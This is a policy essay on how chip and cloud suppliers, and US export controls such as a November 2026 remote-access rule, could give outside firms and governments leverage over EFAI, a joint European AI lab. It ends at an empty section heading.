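# The leverage of chip and cloud suppliers over a joint international AI lab

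## What a joint AI lab buys, and from whom

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a joint AI laboratory launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 by Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a pool of public computing capacity and private investment, set up with the European Commission. A "joint lab" is any AI development project that several governments fund and oversee together. Such a lab can write its own charter, hire its own staff and choose its own research, but it cannot make its own chips. It has to buy them, or buy time on them, from a small number of companies, most of them American. The question is how much say over the lab this gives those companies and their governments.

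EFAI will consist of a public consortium and a laboratory, neither of which exists in law so far. The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form that lets member states run a digital project jointly. According to Libnanews, the consortium will pool national and European computing capacity and be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company. The laboratory will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the leadership, the first research themes and the rules for sharing public resources. Each state must still complete its national procedures for joining, and others may join later. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

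The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged about €800 million of that over five years, as money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include AMD, the American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German retail group Schwarz. The founders have not disclosed how the sum is split between firms, or how much of it will be cash. Reports also differ on who made the pledge. Eska's *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* credits the whole amount to AMD and Schwarz Digits, while Libnanews only lists the two among the founding partners. If Eska is right, AMD may be providing a large part of the lab's early budget. It would still own none of the lab, since the announced plan makes the public consortium the shareholder.

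Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* places the lab among efforts to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The presence of AMD, an American chip firm, at the founding is slightly at odds with that aim. Given the supply chain, though, the founders probably could not have avoided involving an American chip firm somewhere in the project.

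The seven states are studying a contribution of their own: 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the commonest kind of accelerator, which is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. A year has 8,760 hours, so

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running without pause. Real machines do pause. At 80% use the same hours would take about 14,300 chips. For comparison, aicentral, in *Sovereign Compute*, a commentator's newsletter and so a weak source, gives 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for one new data centre near Paris belonging to the French company Mistral, which used them to back $830 million of debt. On that figure, seven governments are discussing roughly the computing power that one European start-up has put on one site.

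Even this comparison is inexact, because the amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. A chip from 2021 does far less in an hour than one from 2026. Libnanews adds that much will depend on whether enough processors can work together on the most demanding experiments. The founders have not said which sites will supply the hours. If the 11,400 chips are scattered over many sites, they could support many small projects and still be unable to handle one large training run.

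EFAI is a research lab, then, and no attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Its founders want models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science. Larger designs do exist:

- The Commission has presented its planned "AI gigafactories" as a "CERN for AI", with around 100,000 chips each according to RCR Wireless' *Inside InvestAI* (2025), or nearly nine times EFAI's figure.
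- A coalition that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to hold 15% of global AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*, reports.
- The Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development would have states outside the two leading AI powers pool their resources to build advanced models.
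- An Intelsat-style design would borrow from the satellite organisation of 1964, in which many states held shares in one common system.

No joint lab has yet worked at the frontier of AI, so this section uses EFAI and Europe's shared supercomputers as proxies.

### From a chip design to a running machine

A supercomputer of the right kind, LUMI-AI, is already on order for a data centre in Kajaani, Finland. The buyer is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and European states buy supercomputers together. Two of EFAI's members, Finland and Poland, belong to the group that will host the machine, though EFAI's founders have not said that they will use it. IT-Online's *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (2026) gives a contract value of €387.8 million, which covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. The private pledge to EFAI would pay for two such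 machines if it were all cash.

The main contractor is Bull, which the French state took back into public ownership in March 2026. Bull supplies the system and the links between processors, Nokia leads on networking and IBM provides storage, according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. Much of the machine is therefore European, but the accelerators (Instinct MI430X) and the general-purpose processors are AMD's.

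AMD depends on a longer supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI industry as a directed graph. Each organisation is a node, and arrows run from "upstream" providers of chips, computing, data, models or other assets to the "downstream" organisations that receive them. An organisation's descendants are all those that can be reached from it by following the arrows, and a shock at that organisation can travel to all of them. The dataset draws on more than 13,000 public documents and covers about 9,700 organisations. The search began from 36 large model developers and misses private deals, so the map shows who supplies whom more reliably than how much they supply.

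A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few providers that a buyer cannot quickly replace one that refuses. The table counts firms with leading-edge products, based on the industry's long-standing structure rather than a 2026 census. The counts are not market shares, which can mislead here because a supplier's ability to replace one that refuses depends on its spare capacity rather than its size.

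| Stage | Firms at the leading edge | Home states |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Two that sell widely (Nvidia, AMD); Google and Amazon, chiefly through their own clouds; Huawei in China | United States, China |
| Lithography | One (ASML) | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Three (TSMC, Samsung, Intel), with TSMC well ahead in accelerators | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | South Korea, United States |
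| Advanced packaging | TSMC first; Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor behind it | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Networking | Several, among them Nvidia, Broadcom and Bull | Mostly United States; France |
| Software stack | In practice one per family of accelerators | The chip designer's |
| Large-scale cloud | Three dominant outside China (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | United States |

The MI430X's design determines what work the chip suits. *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (Lilly, 2026) compares it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin. In 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that physical simulation needs, AMD's chip reaches 288 trillion operations a second against Nvidia's 33 trillion. In 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running finished AI models, Nvidia's reaches 50 quadrillion against AMD's 9.2 quadrillion. Peak figures overstate every chip's real performance,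 but AMD's lead in the first case is about ninefold and Nvidia's in the second about fivefold, so another vendor's accelerator is a substitute only for some kinds of work. A lab like EFAI, whose planned work includes simulation, might reasonably prefer the AMD chip.

AMD owns no chip factories, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns with light of very short wavelength, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines. The tightest chokepoint in the chain is therefore in an EFAI member state. But American law matters there too, because the machines contain American components.

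The processor next needs memory close by, because an accelerator sits idle while it waits for data. Each MI430X carries up to 432 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips that together move up to 23.3 terabytes of data a second. Packaging then joins the stacks and the processor dies into one component, with a precision that few firms can achieve in volume. Packaging is the least well-known stage, but a shortage of packaging capacity has delayed accelerator deliveries before.

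Networking connects thousands of finished accelerators into one machine. Europe has its own networking firms, as LUMI-AI shows, so a supplier's refusal to sell would probably be a nuisance rather than a disaster.

An accelerator comes with a software stack, the drivers, compilers, libraries and management tools it needs before it can run anything. Nvidia's stack is called CUDA and AMD's is called ROCm. A lab that picks an accelerator therefore also picks a stack, and its researchers then spend years writing code on top of it. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing AI models may all rely on one cloud provider or one accelerator supplier, so a customer can switch between them and still depend on the same company.

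Suppliers far upstream are powerful, but they can't easily target a single lab. ASML could stop selling to TSMC, but everybody would eventually suffer, including the lab's rivals, because ASML cannot single out the wafers that will end up in Kajaani. AMD, Bull or a cloud company sells directly to the lab and can delay its order while filling another customer's. A government can affect more suppliers than any one company can, since it can write a rule about a particular buyer and apply it to any firm under its jurisdiction. A joint lab's direct suppliers may therefore matter more to it from day to day than the upstream suppliers that are hardest to replace.

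### Owned or rented, running or on order

A lab can use an accelerator without owning it. EuroHPC will own LUMI-AI, and the six countries of the LUMI AI Factory consortium will host it. Consortia of firms, public bodies and investors will build and run the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time on them, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports. All of EFAI's seven members except Luxembourg and the Netherlands have signed that purchasing agreement.

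A lab that owns its machines controls the building, the power and who has access, but it needs the supplier for repairs, spare parts and software updates. A lab that rents needs the cloud provider's consent every day, but it has less money tied up in hardware and can leave when the contract ends if another provider has capacity. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, acknowledges that renting lowers the barrier to entry but notes that companies with a global cloud can reserve scarce processors for themselves.

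EFAI's plan mixes the two. The states would reserve hours on public machines, which their own institutions or EuroHPC control. The private partners would add computing time, presumably on machines they control. Under the plan as announced, the laboratory itself might own no large computer.

The other distinction is between new supply and the installed base, the hardware already delivered and running. EFAI's lab should open in the second quarter of 2027, but LUMI-AI arrives only in the second half of that year. Gigafactory contracts should allow construction to start in 2027, with operations up to 18 months after signature. The lab's first public hours will therefore have to come largely from existing machines, such as the present LUMI, which also runs on AMD chips. A supplier who refused new orders in mid-2027 would not stop that work. The refusal would do its harm later, and more of it each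 year, because accelerators, as Marciniak notes, depreciate quickly and give way to more efficient generations. A lab that can neither replace nor expand its stock eventually cannot compete, even though it keeps its computers.

### Leverage, capture, and who holds them

Leverage is the ability to change the lab's decisions by threatening to withhold, delay, degrade or reprice supply. Suppose an American official tells the lab that the export licence for its next 5,000 accelerators will go through quickly if it ends its work with a certain foreign university. If the lab then ends work it would otherwise have continued, the official has used leverage, even if the implied threat of delay was polite.

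Capture is lasting control over the lab's decisions by a party that has no such control under the charter. Suppose that after eight years all of the lab's code runs on one vendor's software, the vendor's engineers help decide who gets computing time, and the directors have stopped proposing projects poorly suited to the vendor's next chip. The public consortium still owns every share and nobody has made any threats, but the vendor determines what the lab works on and will continue to do so.

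Both cases are invented, and they need different remedies. A stock of spare chips would help against the official but not against the vendor's engineers.

They also involve different actors, though people who speak of "dependence on American technology" tend to treat these actors as one. A company's power comes from its contracts, prices, technical design and freedom to decide who gets served first. Marciniak calls this "private governance" when such decisions set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. He sees the greatest danger when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, decisions are opaque and there is no effective review. His concern is fundamental rights, but his test applies fairly well to a lab. EFAI plainly needs computing power, and how hard its suppliers would be to replace is a matter of cost. The terms of the partners' contributions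 are undisclosed, and the means of review will depend on statutes that EFAI's founders have yet to write.

A supplier state is a government with legal power over a company or technology on which the lab depends. It can forbid a sale that the company badly wants to make. A chipmaker that turns away a customer loses the revenue, and perhaps the customer's trust for good, while its government bears little of that loss directly. Even if the government licenses the sale, the lab may still be short of chips. TechTarget's opinion piece *The €200B gamble* says that chip suppliers sell according to supply and demand and that the highest bidders will win. A publicly funded lab with a fixed budget would be bidding against the richest companies in the world.

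In practice, company power and government power often arrive together. Building on a trade deal between the EU and the United States, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. The companies can promise chips, but not that Washington will allow their export. At the summit where EFAI was launched, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Her complaint was about governments, but AMD had come as a partner, and what it may gain from that role is a question about company power.

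People who have thought about this mostly accept the supply chain as described and still disagree about what follows from it. They part on four questions:

1. **Delivered hardware.** Can a supplier or its government slow, disable or spoil machines that already stand in the lab's halls? If they can, ownership protects much less than it seems to. If they can't, a lab under pressure has years in which to respond.
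2. **Past use.** How often have suppliers and supplier states really used such power, and have they used it against allies and public institutions or mainly against rivals? A power that its holder has never dared to use on a friend deserves a different weight from one in regular use.
3. **Binding commitments.** Can the members tie a supplier down by contract or treaty, or by the prospect of costs in return? The Dutch position in lithography makes this more than a theoretical possibility, at least for a lab with the Netherlands in it.
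4. **The price of alternatives.** What would the lab pay, in money, time and lost performance, to keep a second chip vendor ready, or to do without one country's technology altogether? Every threat has a ceiling, which is the point where leaving becomes cheaper than giving in.

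## The view that the suppliers' home governments hold a veto

A government outside a joint lab may be able to block the lab's next machine, even if the charter reserves every vote for the members. People who take this view usually have the United States in mind, because American law covers nearly every advanced accelerator on the market, including those made in Taiwan. "Veto" is the right word if Washington can refuse the hardware outright. Even a hint of refusal might change which partners the lab accepts or which projects it drops.

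### Denial and surveillance

The theory comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that networks of money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. This makes countries' dependence on one another less equal than many writers on globalisation had supposed. A state that controls a hub can cut an opponent off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where one guard could see into every cell.

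One of the main cases cited by people who hold this view is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. After September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, under European law and heavy American pressure. A bank outside SWIFT can still move money, but slowly and at a high price.

For either effect, the hub has to be within the state's jurisdiction as well as central, and the state needs laws and agencies through which it can give the hub's owners orders. Farrell and Newman illustrated this with the internet. American companies ran many of its hubs, and American intelligence agencies collected a great deal of data from them, but American law gave the government much less power to make those companies cut foreigners off.

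The obvious hub for a joint lab is accelerator design. Nvidia and AMD are both American, and US export-control law lets officials forbid a sale, so the United States meets the conditions for a chokepoint. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea also meet them, through ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, but those hubs are too far upstream for a refusal to target one lab.

Surveillance has a different legal basis. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control in response to a valid warrant or order, even if the data is stored abroad, such as in a Frankfurt server hall controlled by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If the lab rents from one of these companies, that data could include training sets, code, records of experiments and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

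The Act has limits. Prosecutors need a judge's warrant to get stored content, and probable cause to believe it will yield evidence of a crime. Officials therefore can't use the Act just to learn about the lab's research, though intelligence agencies work under other laws with looser standards. The Act also gives prosecutors no power over a machine like LUMI, which a Finnish public body operates, so a lab on EFAI's plan would be exposed mainly through computing time that it rents or that its private partners contribute. Still, a wilful breach of export controls is a crime in the United States. If prosecutors suspected that a forbidden partner had used the lab's chips, they could seek the cloud provider's records to prove it, and the lab could lose its supply of chips because of what they found.

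### The Blueprint's choice between dependency and weakness

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) draws on Farrell and Newman to argue that states should build a joint lab. Its 29 authors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, address "bridge powers", countries that have their own researchers, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%.

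Such countries, they argue, must choose between dependence and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI systems, the state that hosts the developer could copy sensitive data, withhold its best models, degrade the service or cut it off, and raise the price. Using those systems sparingly would leave them behind the leading states in productivity, science and military power. The authors add in a note that a third outcome may be worse than either, if automation removes the need for labour and countries without frontier models can't take part in whole sectors at any price.

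They compare four options. A country that imports models risks having its access cut off. Openly released models lag by more than six months, they estimate, and national-security agencies may stop the releases as the models become more dangerous. National champions are expensive and duplicate each other's infrastructure. A multinational partnership, with shared costs and guaranteed access, is the only option they rate favourably on all three of their criteria: competitiveness at the frontier, sovereignty and cost.

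In October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries together 79,000. These figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which counts only the clusters it can find evidence for, so the true totals are higher. All of them will have grown since. If EFAI's 11,400 chips were H100s, they would come to about 1% of the American figure.

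These shares show how far behind a joint lab would start. They show much less about whether anyone can stop it, because a country with a small share of the world's chips could be secure if it made its own. The evidence for a veto is in the memo's notes, where Abecassis and colleagues explain that "sufficient computing power" means, in practice, GPUs from the United States, and that their plan assumes continued access to hardware that American companies largely sell. They write that reducing this dependence would take parallel investment in domestic semiconductors. So the partnership would free its members from foreign models, but they would still depend on foreign chips. That may be a good exchange, since a cut-off of chips harms a lab slowly, while a cut-off of a rented model harms its users the same day. But when Abecassis and colleagues credit the partnership with "reinforced sovereignty"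 in their comparison, they are assuming access to chips that a foreign government could cut off.

The same worry leads them to advise the partnership to minimise its use of computing power that is foreign-owned or located in non-member states. It could begin by renting, but they expect the vulnerabilities to grow over time. A provider might expose data and algorithms, insert weaknesses, tamper with a model's behaviour, or end access in a crisis. They allow that better hardware security could one day make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical control. LUMI-AI meets their criteria because it has a European public owner and is located in a member state, but its accelerators still come from AMD.

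### How American law follows a chip abroad

The memo's term for those GPUs, "US-produced", is slightly wrong because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, but that doesn't put them beyond American control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them have their own entries on the control list. Licence requirements apply to exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "transfers (in-country)", which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. BIS can grant a licence, refuse it, or attach conditions.

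The foreign direct product rule extends this to goods that have never been in the United States. Broadly, a foreign-made item falls under the regulations if it is a listed kind of product made with certain American technology, software or equipment and is going to a destination the rule covers. Advanced accelerators generally meet the first condition because chip factories everywhere use American design software and production machines. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the version of the rule for advanced computing still covers destinations worldwide.

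According to the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made chip under these rules remains under them inside a foreign-made board or server. If TSMC made an AMD accelerator in Taiwan, Bull built it into a rack in France and a truck took the rack to Finland, American law would apply at every stage. A lab would therefore not avoid these rules by buying from a European server maker.

This does not mean that such a delivery needs a licence today. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that data centres in Europe may keep buying and running covered American hardware for ordinary customers. The US government has the legal power to require a licence, but for now that power would mostly affect a lab in Paris when the lab took on an unusual partner.

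### The data-centre control of November 2026

That situation became more likely on 16 November 2026, two weeks before EFAI's launch, when BIS released an interim final rule on "remote access". The rule took effect three days later, with public comments to follow. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but had apparently been free to rent time on them elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how data centres grew up in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to serve them.

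The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies a control on use to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to or for companies that are based in a restricted country or have an ultimate parent there. The restricted countries are Macau and the states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran and, on Katten's list, Iraq, Lebanon, Cambodia and Venezuela. A lab with worldwide membership could easily include one of these countries.

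Four features matter to a joint lab.

- **Installed chips.** If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs authorisation, although no hardware moves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the duty falls on whoever has the hardware, including an operator that played no part in importing it.
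- **Linked sites.** Capacity counts together across data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Sharing workloads between sites is much of the point of a pool, so a pooled lab can't easily stay under the limit by spreading a partner's work around.
- **Customers' customers.** Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, where BIS extends the control to a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one.
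- **Duty to inform.** Exporters must be able to show what checks the data centre runs on its customers. If it can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

The last of these gives Washington something close to a panopticon effect, even if no American cloud provider is involved. AMD would have to ask the lab who uses its machines, and BIS could then ask AMD. Lawyers are already writing the government's demands into contracts. Katten recommends that data centres prohibit restricted-country use in their agreements and reserve the right to audit customers, suspend them and terminate their contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need. A lab that rents capacity should therefore expect its lease to include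 terms that enforce American export policy, even though the lease is governed by European contract law.

The rules are stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Covered chips for these countries now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Singapore and Brazil would be natural members of a wider joint lab. If the lab built its own site in Singapore, it would need a licence for the chips, while an American cloud company there would only have to ensure that its supplier reported the purchase. The exemption therefore gives the lab a reason to rent from foreign owners, which Abecassis and colleagues advise against.

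The Secretary of Commerce may also add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If a government tolerates evasion, BIS says the consequences may include import restrictions, new chip licensing, a lower standing in the export-control system, and sanctions on the people and firms involved. A member state would have to weigh these consequences before sheltering a lab that ignored an American order.

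### A pool of 11,400 chips and a Chinese partner

BIS calculates a chip's TPP from its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation, and takes the highest result. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This matches the limit of about 750 H100 or H200 chips given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That is about one-fifteenth of a pool of 11,400 such chips, so a Chinese company with 5% of the pool (570 chips) would be under the limit, and one with 10% (1,140 chips) would be well over it.

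Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, because BIS set it in units of performance. The table applies the same formula to the peak 4-bit speeds that Lilly gives for the two chips compared in the previous section.

| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Share of an 11,400-chip pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 | one-fifteenth |
| AMD MI430X | about 36,800 | about 330 | one thirty-fifth |
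| Nvidia Vera Rubin | about 200,000 | about 60 | less than one in 180 |

The lower two rows use manufacturers' peak figures, which BIS may count differently. Still, if BIS keeps the threshold unchanged, each new generation of hardware will bring smaller collaborations under the control. WilmerHale already calls the threshold notably low, at less than half the amount the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship without a licence.

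The length of use may matter less than expected, because the threshold measures computing power, not hours. A partner that used 1,000 H100s for one week would consume 168,000 GPU-hours, under 0.2% of the 100 million that EFAI's members are considering for a year, but would still have access to more than 12 million TPP. It is unclear whether BIS would pursue so short a run.

A joint project can require a licence even if the Chinese partner never logs in to the lab's computers. If the lab agreed to develop a driving model with a Chinese carmaker, and the lab's own staff trained it on 3,000 chips in Finland, then under the preamble's wording the lab would be training a model for a restricted company. The 3,000 chips would probably count, and the operator would need a licence. The same reasoning applies to European firms with Chinese owners. Kuka, a robot maker in Augsburg, belongs to the Chinese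 group Midea, and a lab that wants models of the physical world might well want to work with it. The lab could do so freely on a small scale, but a large joint training run would need permission from Washington.

If the lab puts a model's weights on the internet, Chinese companies will download them, and it is harder to say whether the lab has then "provided" the model to them. The word ordinarily suggests delivery to somebody in particular, and it would be odd for BIS to treat every open release as a breach. But for a publicly funded lab that plans to publish its results, this is probably the first point to settle with a lawyer.

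The position of Chinese public institutes is also unclear. BIS's summary refers to "companies", and a university or state laboratory is not a company in the ordinary sense. It would still be risky for the lab to conclude that it could share any amount of computing time with one. An older control, which Holland & Knight quote, applies where any "entity" with headquarters in a restricted country buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The customer checks under the new rule concern ownership or control by "persons", which in the export regulations includes governments and their agencies. BIS can also close the gap by writing to a supplier to say that specified items for a particular person or destination need a licence.

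If China were a member, its vote alone would not make a lab with its seat in Paris a Chinese company. But Holland & Knight read the rule as covering control as well as ownership, so a blocking vote or a right to appoint the director would be riskier than one vote in twelve. China could also count as the purchaser if it paid its share by buying accelerators for the pool, and the older control has no 12-million threshold to exempt a small contribution.

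A licence application under the new control could succeed, because BIS reviews these case by case, whereas it presumes denial for most direct sales to restricted countries. But the licence can come with intrusive conditions on how a data centre is run. The November rule abolished a scheme for approved data centres under which, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS could require new security measures, bar particular people and send US officials to inspect the site. The conditions for selling certain chips to China, in the Federal Register (2026), include a cap on volume and checks by the buyer against unauthorised remote users. A lab that accepted terms like these would get its chips but give an American agency some say over who could enter the building.

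### Legal power and the will to use it

The rule's legal basis is weaker than its reach suggests. BIS had earlier advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. WilmerHale point out that BIS had also lobbied for a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed one. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 wording on chips "for an entity" in China covered remote use all along, which would make old rental deals violations. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about past deals contestable.

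These doubts would be of limited help to a joint lab. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary grounds for challenging an American agency in court. The decision to take the legal risk would also belong to a supplier such as AMD or Nvidia, not to the lab. Because the same regulator oversees its whole export business, the supplier will often refuse a legally doubtful order that a court might have allowed.

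The greater weakness of the veto argument is that the US government may have little motive to use a veto. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November rule to stop Chinese companies from renting technology they may not buy. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it also says it is committed to spreading American technology worldwide for legitimate commerce. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were split over issuing it. Even a measure against China, then, met resistance inside the government. An order to deny chips to an allied public laboratory would presumably meet more, including from American chipmakers.

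Policy could still move the other way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note recent remarks by the president about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad, though nobody yet knows what will come of them. Washington could legally make a joint lab's next purchase depend on a licence, and for some partnerships it already does. But the text of a regulation is poor evidence of how likely Washington is to refuse a friendly government, which is better judged from its conduct.

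## The view that the supplying companies can capture the lab

A supplier can gain a say in a joint lab's work without refusing the lab anything. People who hold this view worry about the chipmaker whose software all the lab's code runs on, or the cloud provider whose engineers work in the next office, and would do so even if Washington never denied a licence. Their theory comes from economists who wrote about factories and printing presses in the 1970s, and their best modern evidence comes from deals between American cloud companies and AI developers.

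### Bargaining after the investment

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian set out the theory in a 1978 article, *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. In their example, a publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500 and the owner will still accept, because the next-best customer would pay less. The $2,000 difference is an "appropriable quasi-rent", the part of an asset's earnings that depends on one partner, who can therefore take it. Economists call it hold-up when one side makes such a demand after the other has invested.

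In the printing example the buyer presses the supplier for better terms, but when the buyer is an AI lab, it has made most of the investments that would lose value with another vendor. These include code tuned to one accelerator, cooling built for its racks, and staff knowledge of its quirks.

Fixing future terms in the first contract rarely protects a buyer from a supplier's later leverage. The economist Oliver Williamson explained that every long contract is incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, and that some partners will exploit the gaps. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) he described a "fundamental transformation", in which a buyer chooses among many bidders at the start but faces only one with a real chance at renewal. A lab that signs in 2027 can't set the price of a 2031 chip that no one has designed yet. It will have to renegotiate, and by then it may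 have years of code that runs properly only on one vendor's machines.

The most famous case of hold-up is disputed, though. Klein and his co-authors argued that Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under a long exclusive contract, exploited its position until General Motors bought it in 1926. Ronald Coase reexamined the documents and argued in 2000 that this exploitation never happened. The logic of hold-up doesn't depend on this case, but a supplier that could exploit a customer won't necessarily do so.

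### An invented upgrade

The following figures are invented. A joint lab needs a new machine, and two vendors each offer one for €1.0 billion. All the lab's code runs on the first vendor's chips. Moving to the second would cost €200 million in porting (rewriting and testing the code) and €150 million in delayed research. The lab should therefore stay with the first vendor at any price up to

€1.0 billion + €200 million + €150 million = €1.35 billion.

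Suppose the lab had earlier spent €180 million on portable software, which cut the total moving cost to €100 million. The ceiling would then be €250 million lower, at €1.10 billion.

Whether the €180 million was well spent depends on how much the vendor would have charged without portable software. If it would have charged up to the ceiling, the lab gains €70 million on the first upgrade. If it would have taken only half of what it could, portability saves €125 million per upgrade, leaving the lab €55 million worse off after one upgrade but €70 million better off after two. Portable software is therefore a better purchase for a lab that expects to last. Real porting costs vary widely with the code.

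The vendor could also leave the price at €1.0 billion and ask instead for early access to results, a seat on the committee that allocates computing time, or a promise to buy the next machine from it too. A public lab with a fixed budget may find such a concession easier to make than a payment of €350 million. But if the lab promises to keep buying, leaving the vendor will cost more next time, and a series of ordinary negotiations could in this way lead to capture.

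Vendors competing for the first sale give some of this back to the lab. A vendor that expects an extra €350 million later can afford a large discount or a gift now. The lab may be no poorer overall, but it will have taken money early in exchange for a weaker position later. This theory predicts a generous founding contribution, but a vendor might also make one for marketing or goodwill, so the gift alone is weak evidence of capture.

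### Why a supplier might invite a rival

Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988) that a monopolist can profit from creating its own competitor. Suppose customers must spend money adapting to a product to use it, and the seller can't credibly promise to keep later prices low. Customers who expect to be overcharged later will adapt less, or not at all, and the seller loses business. If the seller licenses another firm to make the same product from some later date, customers know that future prices can't rise far. The seller gives up some of its later profit in exchange for a larger market.

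AMD once held such a licence. IBM wanted a second source, or alternative supplier, for the Intel processor in its personal computer, so Intel signed a technology-sharing agreement with AMD in 1982. By the time Intel brought out its 386 processor in 1985, Intel's design had become the industry standard, and the company declined to give AMD the plans for the new chip. AMD won in arbitration, but only in 1992, after it had engineered its own version. Intel had the most reason to share while customers were still choosing a processor, and much less once they had committed to its design.

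AMD is now the challenger to Nvidia and similarly offers openness. AMD's *Building Europe's Sovereign AI Future*, a sales page aimed at European governments, promises "freedom from vendor lock-in". The promise is partly justified, because much of AMD's ROCm software is open source and code written for its programming interface can also be compiled for Nvidia chips. However, no other company sells an accelerator built to run on ROCm, so a lab using AMD's open software can still buy the chips that software was tuned for from only one company. AMD's openness also suits its present position in the market, and the history of the 386 gives a lab reason to get any such promise in writing early.

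### Software and the queue for chips

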